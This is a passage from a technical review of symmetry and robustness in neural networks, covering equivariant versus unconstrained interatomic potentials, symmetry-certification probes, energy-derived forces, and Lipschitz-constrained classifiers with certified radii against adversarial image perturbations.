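| Nano, polyphase | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| Small, unmodified | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| Small, polyphase | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

Only polyphase sampling reaches 100%, and only for the whole-pixel shifts it was built for. The alias-free models handle both kinds of shift well, but they can't guarantee invariance because they still use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that creates unlimited frequencies. Replacing it with a polynomial would have made the invariance exact, but Michaeli and Soudry found that this reduced performance significantly. Approximate invariance is good enough for many purposes. When an adversary chose the worst whole-pixel shift for each image, the unmodified nano model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9%, while the alias-free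 model's fell from 70.5% to 69.9%.

### Moving inputs

A proof of equivariance to shifts of a still image does not extend to video in which the shift grows from frame to frame. *Flow Equivariant Recurrent Neural Networks* (Keller, 2025) shows this for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next. Suppose the memory adds up its inputs. On the ring, a pulse that stays at the first position for three steps leaves (3, 0, 0, 0), and a pulse that moves one place per step leaves (1, 1, 1, 0). No shift turns one into the other, although the network is equivariant when the whole sequence shifts by a fixed amount.

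To fix this, Keller applies the lifting idea to velocities instead of orientations. The network keeps one copy of the memory for each velocity in a chosen set and shifts each copy at its velocity between steps. In the copy that moves with the pulse, the three inputs land on the same spot and add up to 3, as they do for a pulse at rest.

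## Choosing between built-in symmetry and symmetry learned from data

When a task has a known symmetry, a designer can build it into the network or train an ordinary network on transformed copies of the examples (data augmentation), which makes the symmetry only approximate. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from networks for molecules and materials. Until a few years ago, nearly all of these networks had rotation symmetry built in, even though exact equivariance in three dimensions requires computationally intensive operations.

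### Large models without built-in rotation symmetry

The best-known departure is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure. AlphaFold 2 was equivariant by construction and described each amino acid by its own set of coordinate axes. AlphaFold 3, presented in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), dropped the built-in equivariance. The review *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains that the new version starts from random noise and gradually refines the atoms' raw coordinates, without local axes. This lets the same architecture handle proteins, DNA, drug molecules and ions. Its success shows that a leading system can do without built-in rotation symmetry, but not that dropping the symmetry helped, because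 the designers changed much else at the same time.

Interatomic potentials have moved in the same direction. These networks take the positions and elements of a set of atoms and output the energy and the force on each atom, and chemists use them in place of slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Orb and PET (the Point-Edge Transformer) learn rotation symmetry from data. Like almost all current potentials, they still build in symmetry under translations and reorderings of the atoms.

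Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, give a rough argument for drawing the line there. Suppose training must cover each symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 ångström (Å), a small fraction of the length of a chemical bond. An atom with 30 neighbors has 30! orderings of them, far too many to sample. Shifts inside a repeating box 10 Å wide would take about a million copies of each structure, and shifts in open space would take infinitely many. For rotations, the relevant neighbors lie within about 4 Å, so the copies have to cover a sphere of that radius:

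$$\frac{4\pi\,(4\ \text{Å})^2}{(0.1\ \text{Å})^2} \approx 20{,}000.$$

A large dataset can supply that many copies because it already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Learning mirror symmetry requires only two copies, the original and its reflection.

### How the advantage changes with scale

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), an early controlled comparison, found a lasting advantage for built-in symmetry. The researchers trained networks to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has the same overall design but is equivariant under rotations, translations and reflections.

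Every run in one set used $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations for training, but the amount of distinct data varied. With little data, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when training made thousands of passes over the data, with new random transformations in each pass. It made no difference when training used each example only once.

With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model still had about half the loss of the ordinary one at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. This advantage did not clearly grow or shrink with the amount of computation $C$. The loss fell as $C^{-0.268}$ for the ordinary transformer and as $C^{-0.236}$ for the equivariant one, and the confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap. However, the comparison counts theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ by up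 to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of interatomic potential on up to 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once, and fitted the loss as a power of model size, data and computation. A larger exponent means the loss falls faster as these increase.

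| Architecture | Treatment of rotations | Model-size exponent | Data exponent | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | None built in | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Invariant distances and angles | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Equivariant features of higher order | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.403 |

Under these fits, ten times the computation cuts the plain network's loss by 28% and eSEN's by 60%. The higher-order designs also improved fastest when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations.

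They also tried a penalty term that added the error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the plain network's loss. The compute exponent stayed the same. Since each example took six times as much computation, the fitted curve implies a loss nearly 30% higher for the same total computation. They tested only this form of penalty. In a separate test with 100 passes over 1% of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap to eSEN kept growing with computation.

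The arithmetic of the fits shows where the two studies part. Both use the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the computation is proportional to $ND$. At the best split of a budget, both terms shrink at the same rate, so the loss falls as $C^{-\gamma}$ with

$$\gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

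In the collision task, built-in symmetry raised $\beta$ from 0.38 to 0.73 but lowered $\alpha$ from 0.91 to 0.35, and the two changes nearly cancel. In the molecular task, it raised both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that $\alpha$ may be low in the collision task because their equivariant network can represent free flight and gravity with very few weights but needs many more to handle collisions precisely.

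The choice of networks matters too. Brehmer and colleagues compared two closely related networks, whereas the four potentials differ in more than symmetry. In GemNet-OC, a single message depends on four atoms, which may explain part of its lead over EGNN. The best evidence that symmetry itself affects the exponent comes from eSEN, whose exponent improved when the highest feature order was raised from 2 to 4.

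Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also left out the strongest unconstrained designs. Ordinary transformers were unstable in their training runs, and their study did not cover the kind of pretraining that Orb uses. Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model with 730 million weights and found that it identified stable materials about as well as eSEN on the public Matbench Discovery benchmark. The F1 scores, which account for both missed materials and false alarms, were 0.924 for PET and 0.925 for eSEN. PET needed more passes over the data than equivariant models usually do, but each pass took less computation. Because this comparison did not hold the training budget fixed, it cannot refute the fitted exponents. It does make them weak grounds for predicting that every unconstrained model will fall behind.

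### A test of 64 trained potentials

Low error on test structures doesn't show how well a potential respects a symmetry. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) therefore tests 64 pretrained potentials against facts that hold for the true energy of any material. These tests need no quantum-mechanical calculation for comparison because the right answer is known in advance. For example, rotating a cluster of atoms should not change its energy at all.

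They ran fourteen probes on each model. Each probe measures a deviation $d$ from the exact value and converts it into a score

$$S = e^{-d/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the probe is. A perfect model scores 1. The probes cover symmetry, the consistency of energies with forces, behavior in thermal equilibrium, and smoothness.

For the rotation probe, they took a cluster of 13 atoms, recorded its energy and forces, and repeated this after each of eight random rotations. If $R$ stands for the positions and $Q$ for a rotation, the exact laws are $E(QR) = E(R)$ for the energy and $F(QR) = Q\,F(R)$ for the forces. The score is

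$$S = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_E}{0.001\ \text{eV}} - \frac{d_F}{0.001\ \text{eV/Å}}\right),$$

where $d_E$ and $d_F$ are the average violations of the two laws and eV is the electronvolt, the usual unit of energy for atoms. They averaged the scores over ten chemical elements.

The table shows three of the fourteen scores for six models. The last column tests whether the forces match the slope of the energy.

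| Model | Rotations | Mirror images | Forces match energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MP-0 (large) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| eSEN-30M-MPtrj | 0.977 | 0.035 | 0.988 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 | 0.997 |
| ORB-v3, forces from energy | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.823 |
| ORB-v3, direct forces | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.208 |

Most families with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98, while the PET, Orb and AllScAIP models, which learn the symmetry from data, scored close to zero. The two EquiformerV2 models scored only 0.05 and 0.02, even though their designers describe the architecture as equivariant.

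A model can score close to zero even when its errors are small. If rotation changes the energy by 0.004 eV and the forces by 0.004 eV/Å, the score is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.0003, but an error of that size may be harmless in a simulation. Rounding errors lower the scores of models that run in 32-bit arithmetic, so a score slightly below 1 does not necessarily indicate a design flaw.

DPA-4-Pro and eSEN-30M-MPtrj guarantee rotational symmetry but not mirror symmetry, which designers often leave out to save computation. To detect violations of mirror symmetry, Hänseroth and Dreßler built a crystal in which that symmetry alone forces one component of the shear stress to be zero. The other two shear components must be zero because the crystal is also symmetric under a half turn, so they serve as controls. A model that violates only mirror symmetry correctly predicts zero for both controls but a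 nonzero value for the first component. In a simulation where the crystal can change shape, this false stress slowly skews the crystal's angles.

Training on large datasets did not reliably produce mirror symmetry at this precision, even though it should be the easiest of these symmetries to learn. Group averaging over the crystal and its inverted image restores the symmetry exactly but doubles the computation.

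Hänseroth and Dreßler combine the fourteen scores into a geometric mean, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.95. One very low score pulls this mean down sharply. PET-OAM-XL gets 0.11, although its ordinary average is 0.75. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for the energy between two atoms, gets 0.99 but describes any real material poorly. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the combined one.

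### Forces computed from an energy

The last column of the table concerns a second property that designers can build in. A potential can output forces directly, or it can output only an energy $E$ and compute the force on each atom as

$$F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the position of atom $i$. With the second method, moving the atoms along any path and back to the start does zero net work, for every setting of the weights, because the energy returns to its starting value. Direct forces carry no such guarantee. In two dimensions, the force $F(x,y) = (-y,\,x)$ always pushes counterclockwise, so a particle gains energy $2\pi$ on every trip around a circle of radius 1.

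A local test can detect such forces. For forces that come from an energy,

$$\frac{\partial F_x}{\partial y} = -\frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial y\,\partial x} = \frac{\partial F_y}{\partial x},$$

since the order of differentiation doesn't matter. In the example the left side is −1 and the right side is 1. The derivative also carries symmetry over from energy to forces: if $E(QR) = E(R)$ for every rotation $Q$, differentiating both sides gives $F(QR) = Q\,F(R)$. A designer therefore only needs to make the energy invariant.

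Computing forces directly is two to three times faster than deriving them from the energy, according to Bigi and colleagues, because it skips the differentiation. The two ORB-v3 models in the table share the same main network, so comparing them shows fairly cleanly how much direct forces weaken the match between forces and energy. The score for that match is 0.21 with direct forces and 0.82 with energy-derived ones. The 0.82 falls short of 1 at least partly because the probe estimates slopes from finite steps, which must be coarser in 32-bit arithmetic.

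The guarantee assumes that the energy is smooth. Some versions of ORB-v3 use only a limited number of neighbors for each atom, so the energy jumps slightly when one neighbor replaces another. Hänseroth and Dreßler note that the total energy drifts in simulations with such a version, even when the forces are derivatives of the energy.

They also show that these guarantees may do little to keep a simulation from failing. They retrained a small MACE model on 572 calculations for a single material, allowing all its weights to change. Of the three retraining methods they tried, this one gave the lowest force error on held-out structures. The model still passed the tests for rotations, mirror images and energy-derived forces, as its architecture guarantees. But in a simulation of a related sulfur crystal, the temperature rose from 300 K to nearly 2,000 K within 100 steps, and soon afterward the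 simulation produced positions that were not finite numbers.

### When small symmetry errors matter

Simulations with PET suggest that many results still hold when the model slightly violates rotation symmetry. The group in Lausanne that develops PET ran most of these simulations, so independent tests would be useful.

Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (*Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, 2024) trained PET on 1,593 configurations of bulk water, randomly reorienting each one in every pass. They compared the plain model with a version that averages its predictions over 36 rotations and reflections. The structure and diffusion rate of liquid water did not differ measurably between the two versions. For ice, the forces differed by less than 0.001 eV/Å and the final positions by about 0.001 Å. A force difference of 0.001 eV/Å would by itself lower Hänseroth and Dreßler's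 rotation score to 0.37.

A test on a single water molecule in a vacuum showed the plain model's errors more clearly. Nothing outside the molecule acts on it, so its angular momentum should stay constant, but the model produced a small false torque that made the axis of rotation wander. The training data contained no isolated molecules. Langer and colleagues warn that no amount of testing can rule out inputs on which such a model fails badly.

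Small errors can also move a system out of an unstable equilibrium. Titanium atoms in a body-centered cubic crystal are in such an equilibrium at low temperature, because the crystal's symmetry makes the force on each atom exactly zero. An equivariant model keeps the atoms in place. Bigi and colleagues found that with PET, a slight directional error in the stress pushed the crystal toward a quite different, more stable structure. Averaging over a grid of rotations only delayed the change, but removing every force component that violates the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

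Such changes matter most in automated work. Bigi and colleagues relaxed about 257,000 crystal structures into low-energy shapes. At a strict tolerance of 0.01 Å, software recognized the original symmetry afterward in 70% of cases when forces were derived from the energy, and in 16% when they were predicted directly. At 0.1 Å, the figures rose to 88% and 81%, so most of the distortions were tiny. A program that uses the detected symmetry to choose its next calculation could still choose the wrong one.

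A symmetry error can also be judged against the model's total error. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found that the median ratio of symmetry error to total error was 10% for energies, 31% for directly predicted forces and 26% for directly predicted stresses. Because the ratio for energies was so low, better symmetry alone would improve their accuracy only a little.

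They also found that the standard PET model could not learn the order-8 part of the electron density. Higher-order features describe finer variation with direction. When trained on that part alone, PET did no better after 2,000 passes than predicting zero. Its inputs, the distances and directions to neighboring atoms, contain only orders 0 and 1. Adding input features up to order 4 solved the problem while leaving the rest of the network unconstrained.

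Equivariant networks can also fail on such targets, because high orders require a lot of computation and designers often leave them out. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, by Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), gives the example of an atom with six neighbors at the corners of a perfect octahedron. The neighbors' contributions cancel at orders 1, 2 and 3, so a network that keeps only these orders cannot determine the octahedron's orientation, however it combines them. In tests on gold crystals, equivariant models with too low a cutoff often did no better than predicting zero on the higher-order parts of the target. The cutoff unintentionally restricts the functions a network can represent more than the symmetry requires.

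Abbott and colleagues found that larger PET models had lower symmetry error and lower total error, and that the remaining symmetry error hardly affected most of the final results, such as infrared spectra. When a predicted spectrum depended strongly on the molecule's orientation, averaging over orientations usually failed to correct it. The researchers conclude that broken symmetry probably results from having too few similar molecules in the training data. An engineer could therefore rotate an input and treat a change in the answer as a warning.

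### Which symmetries transformers learn easily

A network may learn a general rule for a symmetry without seeing nearly every case, so it may need fewer transformed copies than it would take to cover the symmetry. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small transformers to classify shapes given as sets of points, with a limited number of transformed copies per shape. The transformers needed the fewest copies for shifts and changes of size, and somewhat more for rotations. On a set of everyday objects, combinations such as a shift with a rotation were harder to learn than either alone. Transformations that change angles, such as shearing, remained difficult even with many copies.

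The trained networks used simple rules to remove the effect of the easy transformations. Attention compares points $x_i$ and $x_j$ using the score $x_i^{\mathsf{T}} B\, x_j$, where $B$ is a weight matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, which rotations preserve. For shifts, attention often concentrated on a single point of the shape, and the network approximately subtracted that point's position from the others. These rules also worked for larger transformations than those in training.

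This helps explain why transformers do well on molecules, where the relevant symmetries are among the easy ones. However, the experiments used networks of only two blocks, and the invariance was approximate.

### When each choice is justified

Symmetry under reordering should be built in whenever it holds, because doing so adds little overhead and there are far too many orderings to sample adequately. Energy-derived forces are safer for calculating vibrations and for long simulations that must conserve energy. Direct forces are faster and can still be useful early in training. Bigi and colleagues first trained their largest model with direct forces, then fine-tuned it with energy-derived ones.

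The case for building in rotational symmetry is strongest when a single violation can spoil the result, as with isolated molecules or automated searches that depend on exact crystal symmetry. It is also strong when data are scarce and compute is too limited for many augmented passes. The designer should check that the highest order of the features is high enough for the target and test mirror images separately.

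Learning rotations from data makes sense when the training set is large and varied, speed matters, and the model will run on inputs similar to its training data. It is also the better choice when the task is only approximately symmetric, because an exact constraint would exclude the right answer. The designer should measure whether the symmetry error on the intended inputs is small enough for the accuracy the application needs. Averaging over rotations can reduce the error further, but averaging over a finite grid does not guarantee exact symmetry for all rotations.

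## Bounding how fast the output can change

Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues recount a decade of defenses that worked against known attacks and then failed against better ones. Limiting how fast the output can change gives stronger protection, because it yields a distance from the original input within which no attack can succeed, even one not yet invented.

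### The Lipschitz constant and the product rule

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ that satisfies

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope. The absolute value $|x|$ has constant 1, and $e^x$ has no finite constant because its slope grows without limit. Two outputs of a 1-Lipschitz network are never farther apart than their inputs. Distances below are Euclidean unless otherwise stated.

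A linear layer turns the difference $x - x'$ into $W(x - x')$, since the offset cancels. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm $\lVert W \rVert$, the largest singular value of $W$ (the singular values are the stretch factors along a certain set of perpendicular directions). ReLU has constant 1. Because the factors of successive layers multiply, a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_K$ satisfies

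$$L \le \lVert W_1 \rVert\, \lVert W_2 \rVert \cdots \lVert W_K \rVert.$$

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be well above the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its weight matrices are the column $(1, -1)^\top$ and the row $(1, 1)$. Each has spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so their product is 2, but the true constant is 1. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computed exact constants for ReLU networks that had learned the absolute value from data, and found that the product overestimated them by almost 200% on average.

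Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025). Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization over matrices, analyzes the whole network at once and gives tighter bounds than multiplying the layers' constants. But the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of nonlinear units. Most designers therefore make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which keeps the product at or below 1 for any depth, and look for layers that keep the network's actual constant as close to 1 as possible.

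### From the bound to a certified radius

A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Let $y$ be that class, and let the margin $M(x)$ be its lead over the runner-up:

$$M(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x).$$

Suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, and the scores change by $\Delta = F(x+\delta) - F(x)$. The length of $\Delta$ is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The lead of $y$ over another class $j$ changes by $\Delta_y - \Delta_j$, and

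$$|\Delta_y - \Delta_j| \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert \delta \rVert.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which one score falls and the other rises by the same amount. The lead stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, whenever

$$\lVert \delta \rVert < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. If a 1-Lipschitz classifier gives its top class a score of 3.0 and the runner-up 2.3, the margin is 0.7 and the radius is $0.7/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.49. Benchmarks often use radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. This prediction is certified at 36/255 but not at 1, which would require a margin of about 1.41. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the benchmark radius.

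These distances are modest. They are measured between images represented as lists of color values between 0 and 1. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change of the same length to a single color value of one pixel could take that value from 0 to 1.

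A large margin guarantees little robustness unless $L$ is small. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a small photograph, but changing the image by a distance of 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't increase the certified radius, because it multiplies both the margin and $L$ by ten.

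Computing the certificate takes one run of the network. Randomized smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, according to *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which presents the largest 1-Lipschitz image classifiers so far.

### Penalties and reparameterization

Most methods for imposing the bound aim to make the weight matrices orthogonal. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^{\mathsf{T}}W = I$, which makes all its singular values equal to 1. Multiplying by such a matrix preserves distances, as a rotation or reflection does.

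Parseval networks, an early design from 2017, use a penalty term. For each weight matrix they add

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\, \lVert W^{\mathsf{T}}W - I \rVert_F^2$$

to the loss, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\beta$ sets the strength. The classification loss pulls against the penalty, so the singular values end up near 1 and some of them lie above it. Small excesses add up: if the spectral norm is 1.01 in each of 50 layers, the product rule allows a constant of 1.64. An engineer can measure the norms after training and divide the margin by the resulting bound. That gives a valid certificate for one set of weights, but training alone has guaranteed nothing.

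Reparameterization does guarantee the bound. The simplest version, spectral normalization, divides a free matrix $\theta$ by its own spectral norm. (The usual algorithm approaches that norm from below, so a program that stops it early can exceed the bound.) Other formulas produce orthogonal matrices. For any square $\theta$, the matrix $A = \theta - \theta^{\mathsf{T}}$ is skew-symmetric, meaning $A^{\mathsf{T}} = -A$. Its matrix exponential is orthogonal, because

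$$\exp(A)^{\mathsf{T}} \exp(A) = \exp(-A)\exp(A) = I.$$

The Cayley transform reaches the same goal with a matrix inverse in place of an infinite series:

$$W = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

Since $I+A$ and $I-A$ commute and $W^{\mathsf{T}} = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, we have $W^{\mathsf{T}}W = I$. In two dimensions, let $A$ have zeros on the diagonal and $a$ and $-a$ off the diagonal. The exponential of $A$ is then a rotation by $a$ radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by $2\arctan a$ radians. For $a = 1$, the angles are about 57 degrees and 90 degrees, respectively.

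AOL, short for almost-orthogonal layer, needs neither a series nor an inverse of a full matrix. It rescales the columns of $\theta$:

$$W = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j \left|(\theta^{\mathsf{T}}\theta)_{ij}\right|,$$

where $D$ is diagonal. To see that $W$ never stretches a vector $v$, write $u = D^{-1/2}v$. Since $|u_iu_j| \le (u_i^2 + u_j^2)/2$,

$$\lVert Wv \rVert^2 = \sum_{i,j} u_i u_j (\theta^{\mathsf{T}}\theta)_{ij} \le \sum_i u_i^2 D_{ii} = \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

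Hu and colleagues incorrectly print the formula's exponent as −1. With that exponent, a single weight $\theta = 0.1$ would become 10 instead of the correct value, 1.

A residual connection can double a distance even if the layer inside it is 1-Lipschitz. The convex potential layer (CPL) avoids this by subtracting:

$$f(x) = x - \frac{2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\, \theta^{\mathsf{T}}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x + b).$$

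The slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the ReLU outputs therefore differ by $S\theta(x - x')$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The layer's outputs differ by

$$\left(I - \frac{2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta^{\mathsf{T}}S\theta\right)(x-x').$$

The eigenvalues of $\theta^{\mathsf{T}}S\theta$ lie between 0 and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, so those of the symmetric matrix in parentheses lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying by that matrix can't enlarge the difference. The related SLL layer computes $x - 2\theta D^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta^{\mathsf{T}}x + b)$ with the same $D$ as AOL. Using this $D$ avoids computing a spectral norm, and the AOL inequality completes the proof.

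These constructions treat one layer at a time, or one residual block with a single inner layer. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for residual blocks with several inner layers. It uses one matrix inequality for the whole block, so the inner layers don't each have to be 1-Lipschitz. The paper reports accuracy 3 to 13% higher than with SLL layers across 121 small data sets, mostly tables of measurements.

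Most of these formulas take more computation for convolutions. A convolution that wraps around at the image's edges acts separately on each spatial frequency, so a program can apply the Cayley transform to one frequency at a time. But it must then compute a Fourier transform and its inverse in each of these layers, even after training. For ordinary linear layers, the program can compute $W$ once when training ends and store it, so the trained network runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

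To set a limit $\gamma$ other than 1, a designer can multiply both the input and the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses such networks for controllers of simulated machines, including a pendulum and a small quadrotor. To show that a controller is stable, a verifier has to prove that a kind of energy function keeps falling throughout a region of states. The built-in limit also makes it possible to bound the network's second and third derivatives, so the verifier can check larger pieces of the region at once.

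### Updates that stay on the set of orthogonal matrices

An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to $W$, and the sum is usually no longer orthogonal. The optimizer can multiply instead:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W \exp\!\left(-\alpha\, \frac{B - B^{\mathsf{T}}}{2}\right), \qquad B = W^{\mathsf{T}}\,\nabla \ell(W),$$

where $\nabla\ell(W)$ is the gradient of the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. If the weights start out orthogonal, they remain so.

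Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt this way. Because computing the exponential at every step would take too long, they replace it with the first few terms of its series, such as $I + A + A^2/2$ when $A$ is very small. When their rule allows three terms, one step can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors can accumulate, so they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass over the data.

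LipNeXt's guarantee depends on how its weights were trained. Later fine-tuning with an ordinary optimizer removes the bound, whereas fine-tuning the free parameters of a Cayley layer preserves it.

Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt uses no convolutions. It shifts some of its feature maps one pixel up, down, left or right, which preserves every distance, and mixes the maps with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift. Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single map, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is correct for small kernels but not for kernels as large as the image. For example, on a ring of four values, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves every distance.

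LipNeXt also adds trained position codes to its feature maps. Adding a constant doesn't affect the Lipschitz bound, but it breaks the shift symmetry the layer would otherwise have. On the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, the codes raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 72.1% to 73.2%.

### Why ReLU stacks lose expressive power

The largest possible certificate at an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. As a function of the input, this distance has slope exactly 1 almost everywhere. A classifier can therefore certify as much as possible only if its scores change as steeply as the bound allows.

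ReLU makes it difficult to keep the gradient of a 1-Lipschitz network at length 1. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a product with one factor per layer, and no factor can lengthen it, so it must keep its full length through every layer. A ReLU that returns zero removes its component of the gradient. The gradient therefore keeps its length only if every ReLU with a nonzero component passes its input through unchanged, and a network that does this for every input is linear.

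Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) prove a theorem to this effect in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. Suppose every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and the nonlinear function acts on each value separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. If the network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. The absolute value has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear, so no such network can represent it. Dividing both matrices in the earlier construction by $\sqrt{2}$ meets the norm limit, but the network then computes only $|x|/2$.

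Their remedy, GroupSort, divides the values in a layer into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so it doesn't change the gradient's length. With groups of two, a network can compute the absolute value within the limit. The first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)/\sqrt{2}$. Sorting with the larger value first gives $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt{2}$, and a last layer with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ returns $|x|$. Even with sorting, the product rule isn't exact, and in the *ExLipBaB* experiment it overestimated the constants of unconstrained GroupSort networks by 60% on average.

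Anil and colleagues also explain the preference for orthogonal weights. If a network's weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the matrices can be replaced with ones whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function the network computes. Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, so the others can be smaller, and the slope shrinks in their directions at every layer.

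Residual layers restore the lost functions without sorting. With $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the CPL formula gives $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, on a closed and bounded set, 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function that outputs a single number. The proof for GroupSort by Anil and colleagues uses the largest change in any one input as its distance and doesn't carry over directly to Euclidean distance. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its feature maps and leaves the others unchanged, which is closely related to sorting in pairs.

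### Training for a large margin

A network can be exactly 1-Lipschitz and still have certificates close to zero, because the bound doesn't determine how far apart the scores are. The loss has to reward margin. To aim for radius $\varepsilon$, one option is the hinge loss

$$\max\!\left(0,\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - M\right),$$

where $M$ is now the lead of the correct class over the best other class. The loss falls to zero once that lead is large enough to certify the radius. Another option subtracts $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$ from the score of the correct class during training and then applies the usual classification loss. In the example with scores 3.0 and 2.3, aiming for radius 1 lowers 3.0 to 1.59. The training procedure now treats a correct prediction as a mistake and keeps working on it.

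Choosing a larger target radius involves a trade-off, because images of different classes may be too close together for the network to separate them by the required distance. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for test radii of 36/255 and 1, each with a target radius of up to 1.5 times the test radius.

### Results on photographs

The table gives the ImageNet results that Hu and colleagues report. "Extra images" means training also used pictures from an image generator. Dashes mark results they do not report.

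| Model | Weights | Extra images | Clean accuracy, trained for 36/255 (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Clean accuracy, trained for 1 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
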